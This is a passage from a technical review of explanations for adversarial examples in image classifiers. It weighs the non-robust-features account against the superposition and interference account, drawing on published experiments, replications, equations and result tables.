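In the random-target version, each picture gets a random class, which can occasionally be its own. In the fixed-target version, all pictures of one class get the same new class, so all dogs might be labelled "horse". The experiments also used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet pictures into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects, with a perturbation budget of 3.

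| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original classes, and always answering "dog" could score well over 50%. But the fixed-target labels wouldn't teach a network to do that, since the dog pictures are labeled as another class.

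Fixed targets make a stronger test than random ones because the visible content then predicts the wrong label perfectly, instead of being useless for predicting it. A network that learned from the visible content of dogs labelled as horses would call every real dog a horse. The CIFAR-10 network made this kind of error on 16.2% of test pictures but gave the true answer on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network, 65.5% of answers followed the visible content and only 5.8% were correct.

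*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) shows why the random-target result needs more caution. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's original correlation with the label, but the attack then nudges it towards each target, which creates a weak new correlation that a network can learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust linear features and got 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the random-target set. The fixed-target set gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so he found no sign of this leakage there.

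The result has also been replicated. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reimplemented the experiment and it worked. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, reports both replications and introduces a set of comments in the online journal *Distill*.

If overfitting were the whole cause of adversarial examples, a new network could hardly learn this much, because perturbations would reflect accidents of the training set that don't help with new photographs. The result is much weaker evidence against the linearity account. Ilyas and colleagues also object that some attacks work where a network is clearly not linear, and that less linear networks are no more robust. But both accounts could be true of the same network, because near-linearity explains how a small change to the input can change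 a score so much, but not which patterns the score depends on.

### How faint perturbations can teach

It may still seem odd that a pattern nobody can see outweighs a dog that everybody can. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be the first classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, so that an attack towards label $t$ (either +1 or −1) adds $\varepsilon t w$ to the picture. Suppose the new classifier learns by a very simple rule, which is to multiply each picture by its label and add them all up:

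$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\,(x_i + \varepsilon t_i w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i + n \varepsilon w$$

With random labels, the pictures in the first sum mostly cancel, so its length grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. The perturbations never cancel, because $t_i^2$ is always 1. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel values around 0.5 and a budget of 0.5, the first sum has a length of about 6,200 and the second term has a length of 25,000. So the new classifier's weights are close to $w$, which the first classifier learned from correct labels. Tiny changes add up here across the pictures of a training set, rather than across the pixels of one picture as in the linearity account.

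With fixed targets the visible content doesn't cancel, so the attack has to reverse some patterns outright. Suppose the attacker in the two-direction Gaussian example moves every point by 0.3 towards the other class and then swaps its label. Points labelled +1 now average −0.97 in the high-variance direction, which the attack barely changed, and +0.2 in the low-variance direction, where it reversed the sign. A classifier trained on these points learns the high-variance direction backwards and the low-variance direction correctly. It gives the low-variance direction much more weight, so it still classifies 68% of unaltered points correctly. If the attack had a length of 0.2, the two directions would cancel and accuracy would be about 50%.

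Deep networks are harder to analyse because their gradients differ from picture to picture, and the sum works only to the extent that the gradients towards a class have something in common. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for a trained network and artificial pictures made of patches. Some patches carry a robust feature of the class and others a non-robust one. Replacing only the non-robust features with those of another class makes the network predict that class, with probability approaching 1 as the dimension grows.

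### Trouble with the definition

The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the intuitive idea of a non-robust pattern in the data. Goh combined a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The combination predicts the label because of the first feature, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the second. It therefore meets the definition, although neither of its component features is both useful and non-robust.

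Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their reply to the *Distill* comments, but point out that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would have altered only its useless part, so the useful part would have stayed attached to the wrong label and the new network would have failed on ordinary pictures. This is a good answer, but the experiment then supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Goh considers finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

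Nakkiran goes further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) and calls the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same value on every real image but the opposite sign right next to each one. That function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. The objection is mathematically correct. The definition is informative about a particular dataset only if it restricts which functions count, for example to those that networks learn in practice, and the explanation then depends partly on the networks.

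### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran also built attacks that contain no transferable pattern. He trained a target network $f$ and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, that differed from it only in their random starting weights. PGD then searched for a picture $x'$ that lowers the sum

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

The first term makes the target network predict the wrong class $t$, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class $y$. He then ran the fixed-target relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with these images. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that follow the visible content and its wrong label.

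| Attack | Fools the target network | Transfers to a new network | New network's accuracy on true labels | Agreement with the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks almost always fool their target network but rarely fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. He concludes that some adversarial examples are features and others are bugs, depending on the method of attack.

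Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They argue that fixing the bugs behind some adversarial examples would still leave attacks that exploit useful features. They also see the result as support for their view of transfer, since the attacks that no longer transferred between models also no longer helped a model trained on them to classify ordinary data.

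The reply is fair, but Nakkiran's second term does more than leave out evidence for the target class. It also rewards changes that raise ten networks' confidence in the original class, so his pictures may contain faint evidence for that class, which would help to stop a new network from learning the true classes. The table also weakens one of the original claims. Ilyas and colleagues found that their new network relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ replication with ordinary PGD, the new network's predictions followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The result evidently depends on the details of the attack and the training.

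Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features by any reasonable standard. Each picture is all black or all white, with values near −1 or +1 and a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test picture. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels. The example shows that overfitting alone can produce adversarial examples in a deep network, as Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem showed for a linear one.

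### Learning from wrong labels without attacks

Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) tested whether the perturbations are needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, until it reached 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, along with the wrong labels it gave them. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

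He then trained a network to read MNIST digits and had it label photographs of clothing, so it might label a dress "8". A second network, trained only on these photographs and labels, read real digits with 91% accuracy.

Wallace explains both results, along with the relabelling experiment, as distillation, in which a trained network passes on what it has learned through the labels it produces. In his smallest example, he scattered 32 points at random on a square, gave them random labels and trained a small network to fit them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples made for the first, classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Because the labels were random, the data contained no general pattern, so the second network must have learned the first one's decision boundary.

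Engstrom and colleagues answer that feature distillation restates their own hypothesis, because a second network can only do well on new photographs if the features it gets from the first network are good ones. They add that distillation alone can't explain why networks learn nothing from Nakkiran's pictures, since the labels on those pictures also match the first network's outputs.

Distillation explains how information gets from one network to another, while the usefulness of the features explains why that information works on photographs neither network has seen. Wallace's experiment with 32 points doesn't test performance on unseen data, because he scored the new network on the same points that the first had memorised. Given his results, though, the relabelling experiment shows only that perturbations carry some of what a network has learned about the classes, not that they copy patterns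 found in the same form in real pictures. The interference account of Gorton and Lewis could also explain the result, if overlapping feature directions leave traces of the target class in the perturbation.

### Whether the features survive other ways of training

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful to more than one kind of learner. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised training, which uses labelled pictures. Li's team also tested three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

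They made robust and non-robust training sets by the rebuilding method and trained a network on each set with each training method. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved on the original pictures, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

On CIFAR-10, robust pictures scored at least 0.79 with every method, while non-robust ones scored 0.43 under contrastive learning and 0.31 under the worst method. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, robust pictures scored 0.88 under supervised training and 0.86 under diffusion, while non-robust pictures scored 0.65 and 0.14. Non-robust patterns taken from a contrastive network, which is trained without labels, also worked much less well under a different training method. On CIFAR-10, they gave a new contrastive network 60% accuracy and a supervised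 one 19%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of training.

This doesn't contradict the original definition, which only requires a feature to correlate with the label. Training without labels does not particularly favour keeping a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The experiments do refute a stronger interpretation, in which non-robust features are as much a part of the pictures as shapes and colours, and any good learner would find them.

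The team also found that attacks transfer poorly between training methods, though this depends partly on the attack's design. A supervised classifier kept 70% accuracy under an attack designed with the full contrastive objective. Simplifying the objective step by step lowered its accuracy to 33%, compared with under 1% for an attack designed with the supervised loss.

### How much of the cause lies in the data

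*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* calls adversarial vulnerability "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". Engstrom and colleagues narrow this claim in their *Distill* replies. They say that attacks can also come from bugs, and that the dataset need not be the only cause, because some architectures may be unable to learn the features that others rely on. They still maintain that nothing in standard training makes vulnerability inevitable for every dataset, since standard training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network.

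The training method can greatly affect robustness even when the data stay the same. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes non-robustness to a bias in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Its data form $k$ clusters, divided between two classes. It proves that a small step against the sum of one class's cluster centres, and towards the sum of the other's, flips nearly all of the trained network's answers. If the centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are at right angles, they are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, while the attack needs a step only slightly longer than $2\sqrt{d/k}$. With 100 clusters, that is about a seventh of the distance between centres. The attack works because the network has learned to add up the evidence from all the clusters, so moving the input slightly towards each of several clusters is enough to change the answer.

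## The interference explanation

The interference account concerns how a network stores the patterns it learns, whatever those patterns are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They worked with networks small enough that every feature direction is known, and the clearest evidence for the account still comes from such networks.

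### How features share dimensions

A layer with $n$ units can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more if they may overlap slightly, and that number grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In a layer with 400 units, two directions chosen at random typically have an overlap of only about ±0.05.

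Leaving out the constant offset, a layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference, to which every other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with $v_j$.

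On natural inputs the sum stays small because most features are sparse, or absent from most inputs. For example, the feature being read might overlap by +0.05 with 500 other features and by −0.05 with another 500. If ten of these thousand are active at full strength in a picture, their contributions partly cancel and the false signal is typically about 0.16. The network can remove most signals of that size by subtracting a constant such as 0.3 from the readout (a negative bias) and then applying a ReLU.

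An attacker can choose combinations of features that don't occur in nature. Activating each of the 500 features with positive overlap by 0.04 adds 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1 to the readout, as much as if the target feature were fully present. Moving the same features up or down by 0.04 at random would typically change the readout by only 0.045. This resembles the weight-sum argument, with overlaps in place of weights. Gorton and Lewis add that the attack can be repeated at each layer, since false activations in one layer feed into the next.

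A network that stores features this way gains capacity and pays for it in interference. For a purely linear network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, Elhage and colleagues express the trade-off as a loss with two parts:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction, whose length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and 0 if it drops it. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. A linear network can't lower its loss by storing more features than it has dimensions, but a network with a ReLU on its output can. When only one feature is active, any negative interference it causes in other readouts adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU sets those readouts to zero.

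Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct the features. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two antipodal pairs, or pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

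### Five classes in two dimensions

The same pentagon can serve as a small classifier. The input is five numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network stores the five numbers in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the pentagon. It then computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The directions for neighbouring classes have a dot product of 0.31, and those for classes two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81.

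For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0), the true class is 1. Its score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.31, or 0.69, and the score of class 2 is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.31, or 0.49. The network answers correctly, but class 1 leads by only 0.21 in the scores, compared with 0.30 in the evidence.

An attacker who wants the answer "class 2" should change each input $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (v_2 - v_1)$, which measures how much that input helps class 2 at the expense of class 1. Stevinson and colleagues prove that this is the best ℓ2 attack on the gap between two scores when a network stores and reads its classes along the same directions. These are the values at the point where the answer flips:

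| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |

The largest changes are to inputs 3 and 5, which are evidence for neither of the two classes. Direction 3 is next to direction 2 and points away from direction 1, so raising input 3 increases the score of class 2 and reduces the score of class 1. Lowering input 5 has the same effect, because direction 5 is next to direction 1. Together, these changes account for 72% of the change in the gap between the two scores.

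The answer flips at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.11. At that budget, the gap in the true evidence has fallen only from 0.30 to about 0.22, so class 1 is still clearly the right answer and the altered input is an adversarial example.

With five dimensions, the network could put the directions at right angles, and each score would equal the evidence for its class. The best attack would then lower the evidence for class 1 and raise the evidence for class 2 by the same amount, leaving the other inputs unchanged. The answer would flip at a budget of about 0.21, when both classes have evidence of 0.45. The true class changes at the same point, so this classifier would have no adversarial examples at any budget.

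The attack on the pentagon makes input 5 negative. Many toy experiments use inputs between 0 and 1, and if inputs can't be negative, the attacker has to leave input 5 unchanged. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since the answer still flips at a budget of about 0.14, with a true gap of 0.17.

The pentagon also makes mistakes without an attacker. Given (0.5, 0, 0.4, 0, 0), it scores class 1 at 0.18, class 2 at 0.28 and class 3 at about zero, so it outputs class 2, for which the input contains no evidence. This happens whenever two classes that aren't neighbours are both active and the weaker has more than 62% of the evidence of the stronger. If each class is active in 2% of inputs, independently and with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, such errors affect only about 0.8% of inputs that contain any evidence. Sparsity keeps these errors rare, but an attacker can still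 exploit the overlap.

### Networks that rebuild their inputs

Elhage and colleagues tested the link to vulnerability in their compressing networks. They measured superposition by features per dimension,

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. Since a stored feature has a length of about 1 and a dropped one about 0, this roughly counts the stored features and divides by the space available.

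"Toy Models of Superposition" limited attacks to an ℓ2 size of 10% of the average input's length. Gradient descent was poor at finding good attacks on very sparse data, because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed no gradient back. The paper therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights and used whichever did the most damage. Vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

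The readout formula gives a reason to expect this. Without the ReLU, the most an ℓ2 attack can shift the readout of feature $j$ is

$$\varepsilon \sqrt{1 + \sum_{i \neq j} (v_j \cdot v_i)^2}$$

and when directions of length 1 are spread evenly, the quantity under the root equals the number of features per dimension. It is 2.5 for the pentagon, so an attacker can move a readout about 1.6 times as far as with directions at right angles. For 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

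Elhage and colleagues noted that unlimited training data might not remove this weakness, because superposition would still be the best strategy for a network of this kind. Interference differs in this respect from overfitting, which produced the adversarial examples in the black-and-white problems of Tanay and Griffin and of Nakkiran. But Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there were already good theories that didn't involve it.

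Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks that compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from every input to 10% of inputs. With the attack from the earlier study, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Their main attack instead adds a little noise, so that some ReLUs pass a gradient, and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability also rose with superposition under this attack, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs.

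The dip means the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine vulnerability. Antipodal pairs put two features in each dimension, with the strongest possible overlap between partners, yet they resist attack better than some arrangements with less sharing. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are safer than others but don't explain why. The formula above predicts no dip because it treats all evenly spread directions alike, so the ReLU is a likely cause. When one member of a pair is active, its partner's readout is well below zero, so the ReLU blocks any small false signal there.

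Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features appear, which is a possible confound because it changes the inputs under attack as well as the network. They argue that any bias should work against their finding, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so should make a network harder to attack. That seems reasonable, but they did not measure the effect.

Adversarial training allows a check without changing the underlying data. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had already found that adversarial training reduced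 superposition, though removing it completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the drop with the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted how many features each network had dropped. The count is useful because $\|W\|_F^2$ could fall without any feature being dropped, if every direction became shorter. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the normally trained ones at all four sparsity levels tested between 78% and 90%, a range Elimadi chose because the effect is consistent there. At 98% and above, both kinds of network stored every feature, so the result doesn't extend to very sparse data.

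These results show that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that this reduction makes the networks robust, since the training may change several things at once. Gorton and Lewis found that the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so something else probably helped, perhaps an arrangement of the remaining features that was harder to attack.

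### A classifier whose right answer can be recomputed

The networks in these experiments reconstruct numbers and have no classes, so an attack counts as damaging if it makes the output less accurate. Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification problem that fits the definition of an adversarial example more closely. The input has $k$ blocks of numbers, one for each class. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The true class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A network compresses the input to $m$ dimensions with one linear layer and computes $k$ scores with another. The trained networks are more than 95% accurate.

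The researchers knew the rule that determines the true class, so they could recompute the class after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's output but not the true class. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class.

When $m$ equals $k$, there is no compression and the network can learn directions at right angles. In this case, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts, at any budget they tested. They also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, which remained in superposition. Attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. Successful attacks generally matched the direction predicted from the overlaps closely, including in a version of the network with ReLUs.

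They also varied the number of classes per dimension. Second Look Research, a group that independently repeats published work, re-ran the toy experiments in 2026. The same project produced the 80 image classifiers released as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. The table compares the robust accuracy that the two groups measured in the toy networks at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

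| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Both groups found that robust accuracy falls steadily as more classes share each dimension. The replication also found that attacks between individual pairs of classes succeeded more often when the two classes' directions interfered more strongly.

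The magnitudes differ considerably between the original paper and the replication. The replicators trained their networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think explains why their two-dimensional networks were more robust. With five dimensions and some compression, their networks were less robust, which they attribute to a stronger attack. The original paper describes an attack with random starting points and five restarts, but the released code has neither. Running that code unchanged gave 97.0% for ten classes in five dimensions, against 87.2% in the published table and 70.5% in the replication. The downward trend is reliable, but each percentage depends heavily on how thorough the attack was.

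Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the original table that extra dimensions make a network more robust even when the number of classes per dimension stays the same, but the replication did not reproduce this result. Their figures show the effect at two, three and four classes per dimension but not at one. In the replication, networks with five dimensions were clearly more robust than those with two only at four classes per dimension, and they were less robust at two classes per dimension.

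The results point to crowding, rather than the larger number of classes, as the reason the problems in the table's lower rows are easier to attack. Ten classes in five dimensions were much harder to attack than eight classes in two dimensions, with robust accuracy of 87.2% (70.5% in the replication) compared with 11.1%.

The top row doesn't quite fit the account. If no attack can succeed without compression, robust accuracy in that row should be 100%, but only one of its four figures is. The simplest explanation is that training doesn't always find directions exactly at right angles, even when there is room for them. In that case, a model without compression would be well protected in practice, but some attacks could still succeed.

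### A sufficient cause, a contributing cause or the main cause

Researchers have drawn conclusions of three different strengths from this evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples in a network that would otherwise have none. Stevinson and colleagues hold this view and say explicitly that superposition isn't necessary. They point out that an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and suggest that superposition may be the main weakness where capacity is tight and a minor one elsewhere. The evidence for sufficiency is very good in toy networks. Direct calculation shows this for the pentagon, and two groups have found that vulnerability nearly disappears when each class has its own dimension.

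Gorton and Lewis go further and conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples in general. Because this claim covers working networks, it needs two more premises. One is that such networks use superposition, which is very likely. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 pieces of text from 4,096 dimensions.

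The other premise is that a small change to a picture can activate many interfering features at once. Toy experiments can't test this, because their input is the list of features, so the attacker can adjust each one directly. An attacker working on a photograph can change only the pixels. If activating 500 features by 0.04 each required a visible change to the picture, the interference would exist but a small attack couldn't exploit it. Gorton and Lewis also acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness, so they can't say how much it contributes.

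The strongest claim is that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis state this as fact in their title but treat it as a serious possibility in their text. Elhage and colleagues describe a "superposition maximalist stance" that one could try to defend, but they don't adopt it. Elimadi assumes the most, treating it as already demonstrated that adversarial examples arise from superposition.

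The case for this claim rests on how much it would explain. Attacks would look like noise because they combine many features that share only their overlap with the target. Robust networks would be less accurate because giving up superposition means storing fewer features, and they would be easier to interpret because each unit could represent one feature. Attacks would transfer if similar data led different networks to arrange their features similarly. The claim could also explain the results of the relabelling experiment.

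This is an impressive range of facts for one idea to explain, but most of them were known before the theory was applied to them, and other theories predict several of them too. For instance, the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues also implies that robustness can reduce accuracy and that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful.

Superposition can't be the cause of every adversarial example. The logistic regression model that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has no hidden layer in which to crowd features together, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time. Superposition could still be the main cause in deep networks that store thousands of features.

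A measurement from larger networks also counts against the boldest claim. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses sparse autoencoders, models trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of feature directions. It uses these entries to estimate how many neurons a network would need to store its features without interference. Adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust. If robustness came mainly from storing fewer features, the number should have fallen. A defender could reply that the network had found a safer arrangement for a larger set of features. The dip at antipodal pairs suggests this is possible. But the explanation would then depend on the exact pattern of overlaps, which is much harder to measure in a working network than the number of features.

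## Whether interference adds anything to linearity

The best evidence for interference comes from networks that are linear, or linear apart from ReLUs at the output. These networks also fail when many small changes add up to a large one, so a supporter of the linearity account could cite the same results as evidence.

### The best attack is the gradient

In the classifier that Stevinson and colleagues studied, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$ into activations $h = W_e x$. The score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads that class. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, an attacker has to raise the gap between their scores:

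$$z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top W_e \, x$$

A perturbation $\delta$ adds $(w_k - w_j)^\top W_e \, \delta$ to the gap, whatever the input. Of all the changes with ℓ2 length ε, the one that adds most points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \, \frac{W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)}{\|W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)\|_2}$$

The proof uses only the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and works for any two matrices, whether or not the class directions overlap. The vector $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$ is the input gradient of the gap and plays the same role as the weights $w$ of a two-class linear classifier. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker would use only the signs of the vector's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this attack is exact for logistic regression.

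Multiplying the two matrices together would produce a one-layer classifier with the same answers and the same adversarial examples, but no hidden layer in which to store anything in superposition. The vulnerability is therefore a property of the combined matrix. The narrow layer matters because it restricts which combined matrices training can produce. Elhage and colleagues describe the effect for a network that rebuilds its inputs. Superposition changes the weights from all the inputs to the first output from (1, 0, 0, 0, …) to something more like (1, $c$, −$c$, $c$, …), where $c$ is a small overlap, and an attacker can use all the extra nonzero entries.

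### Adding up overlaps in a crowded layer

A layer with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the sizes that Gorton and Lewis used, shows how much these entries can contribute. Suppose the feature directions are random and have length 1, and the attacker can change the strength of every feature by up to ε. Changing the target feature itself moves its readout by ε. Each of the other 99 features moves it by ε times the size of their overlap, which averages 0.18 in 20 dimensions. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the total is

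$$\varepsilon\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j|\Big) \approx \varepsilon\,(1 + 99 \times 0.18) \approx 19\varepsilon$$

Interference accounts for about 18ε of this. Moving the 99 features up or down at random would typically shift the readout by only 2.2ε.

An ℓ2 budget of ε gives a much smaller number. If the attacker uses the whole budget on the other 99 features, the readout moves by about $\sqrt{99/20}\,\varepsilon$, or 2.2ε. The best attack also changes the target feature and reaches 2.4ε. But most of the difference between the norms comes from the size of the budget. Changing each of the 100 features by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 10ε, and the best ℓ2 attack of that length would move the readout by about 24ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make the same point about images. If each norm's budget allows the same change per pixel, vulnerability depends on dimension in the same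 way in every norm.

The size of the layer matters too. With 500 features in 100 dimensions, there are still five features per dimension, and the average overlap falls to 0.08, but the 499 other features can together add about 40ε under an ℓ∞ budget. At a fixed number of features per dimension, the total grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, the rate Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for the gradients of untrained networks. With 100 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, every overlap is zero and the readout can move by only ε, even though it is just as linear as the crowded one and has just as many inputs.

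### What the alignment figures show

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether PGD finds the perturbation that the formula predicts. They measured the cosine similarity between PGD's perturbation and the predicted one, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table shows their results and those of the 2026 replication.

| Network | PGD, original | PGD, replication | Random changes that succeed, replication |
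|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators think their figures are higher because they let PGD run to the end, while the original experiment stopped it at the first wrong answer.

Stevinson and colleagues compared their figures with those for random directions, which average about zero, and concluded that PGD systematically exploits the geometry of superposition. That baseline is too low, because an attack on a linear network must raise the score gap to succeed, and so must point at least partly along the gradient. When the replicators kept only the random changes that fooled the network, similarity rose to the values in the last column. PGD's similarity is still clearly higher, but the difference is much smaller than with a baseline of zero.

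A more serious problem for this evidence comes from the replication's targeted attacks between every pair of classes. The similarity was above 0.96 for failed attacks as well as successful ones. The match held even in networks with a separate dimension for each class, where the attacks followed the formula and failed. Alignment therefore confirms that PGD finds the gradient of a linear function, as it is designed to do, but it can't show that overlap made the network vulnerable, because the match is just as close when there is no overlap.

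This reading fits the results of two attacks that don't use gradients directly. SPSA estimates the gradient by trying small random changes and comparing the outputs, and its perturbations had similarities of 0.86 and 0.79 in the two larger networks. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, reached 0.55 in the largest. Stevinson and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to gradient attacks. A simpler explanation is that an attack with less information about the gradient produces perturbations that resemble the gradient less.

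They also added ReLUs and constant offsets to the output, and PGD still matched the linear formula at 0.96 and 0.92 in the larger networks. This makes the result less dependent on exact linearity, but the same match would occur if the network stayed nearly linear over the distance of the attack.

Gorton and Lewis offer similar evidence from their reconstructing networks. In an ordinary network, clean inputs activated a few features with little interference between them, while attacked inputs activated many interfering features. In an adversarially trained network, both kinds of input activated only a few features. The pattern in the ordinary network shows that attacks use the overlaps between features. But any attack that follows the gradient will use overlaps wherever they give many features a nonzero weight, so the pattern is little evidence of how much of the damage the overlaps cause.

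### What overlap explains

Comparing networks with and without compression is a better test. The uncompressed networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained are exactly as linear as the compressed ones, but attacks that leave the true class unchanged almost disappear in them, so linearity alone can't explain the difference.

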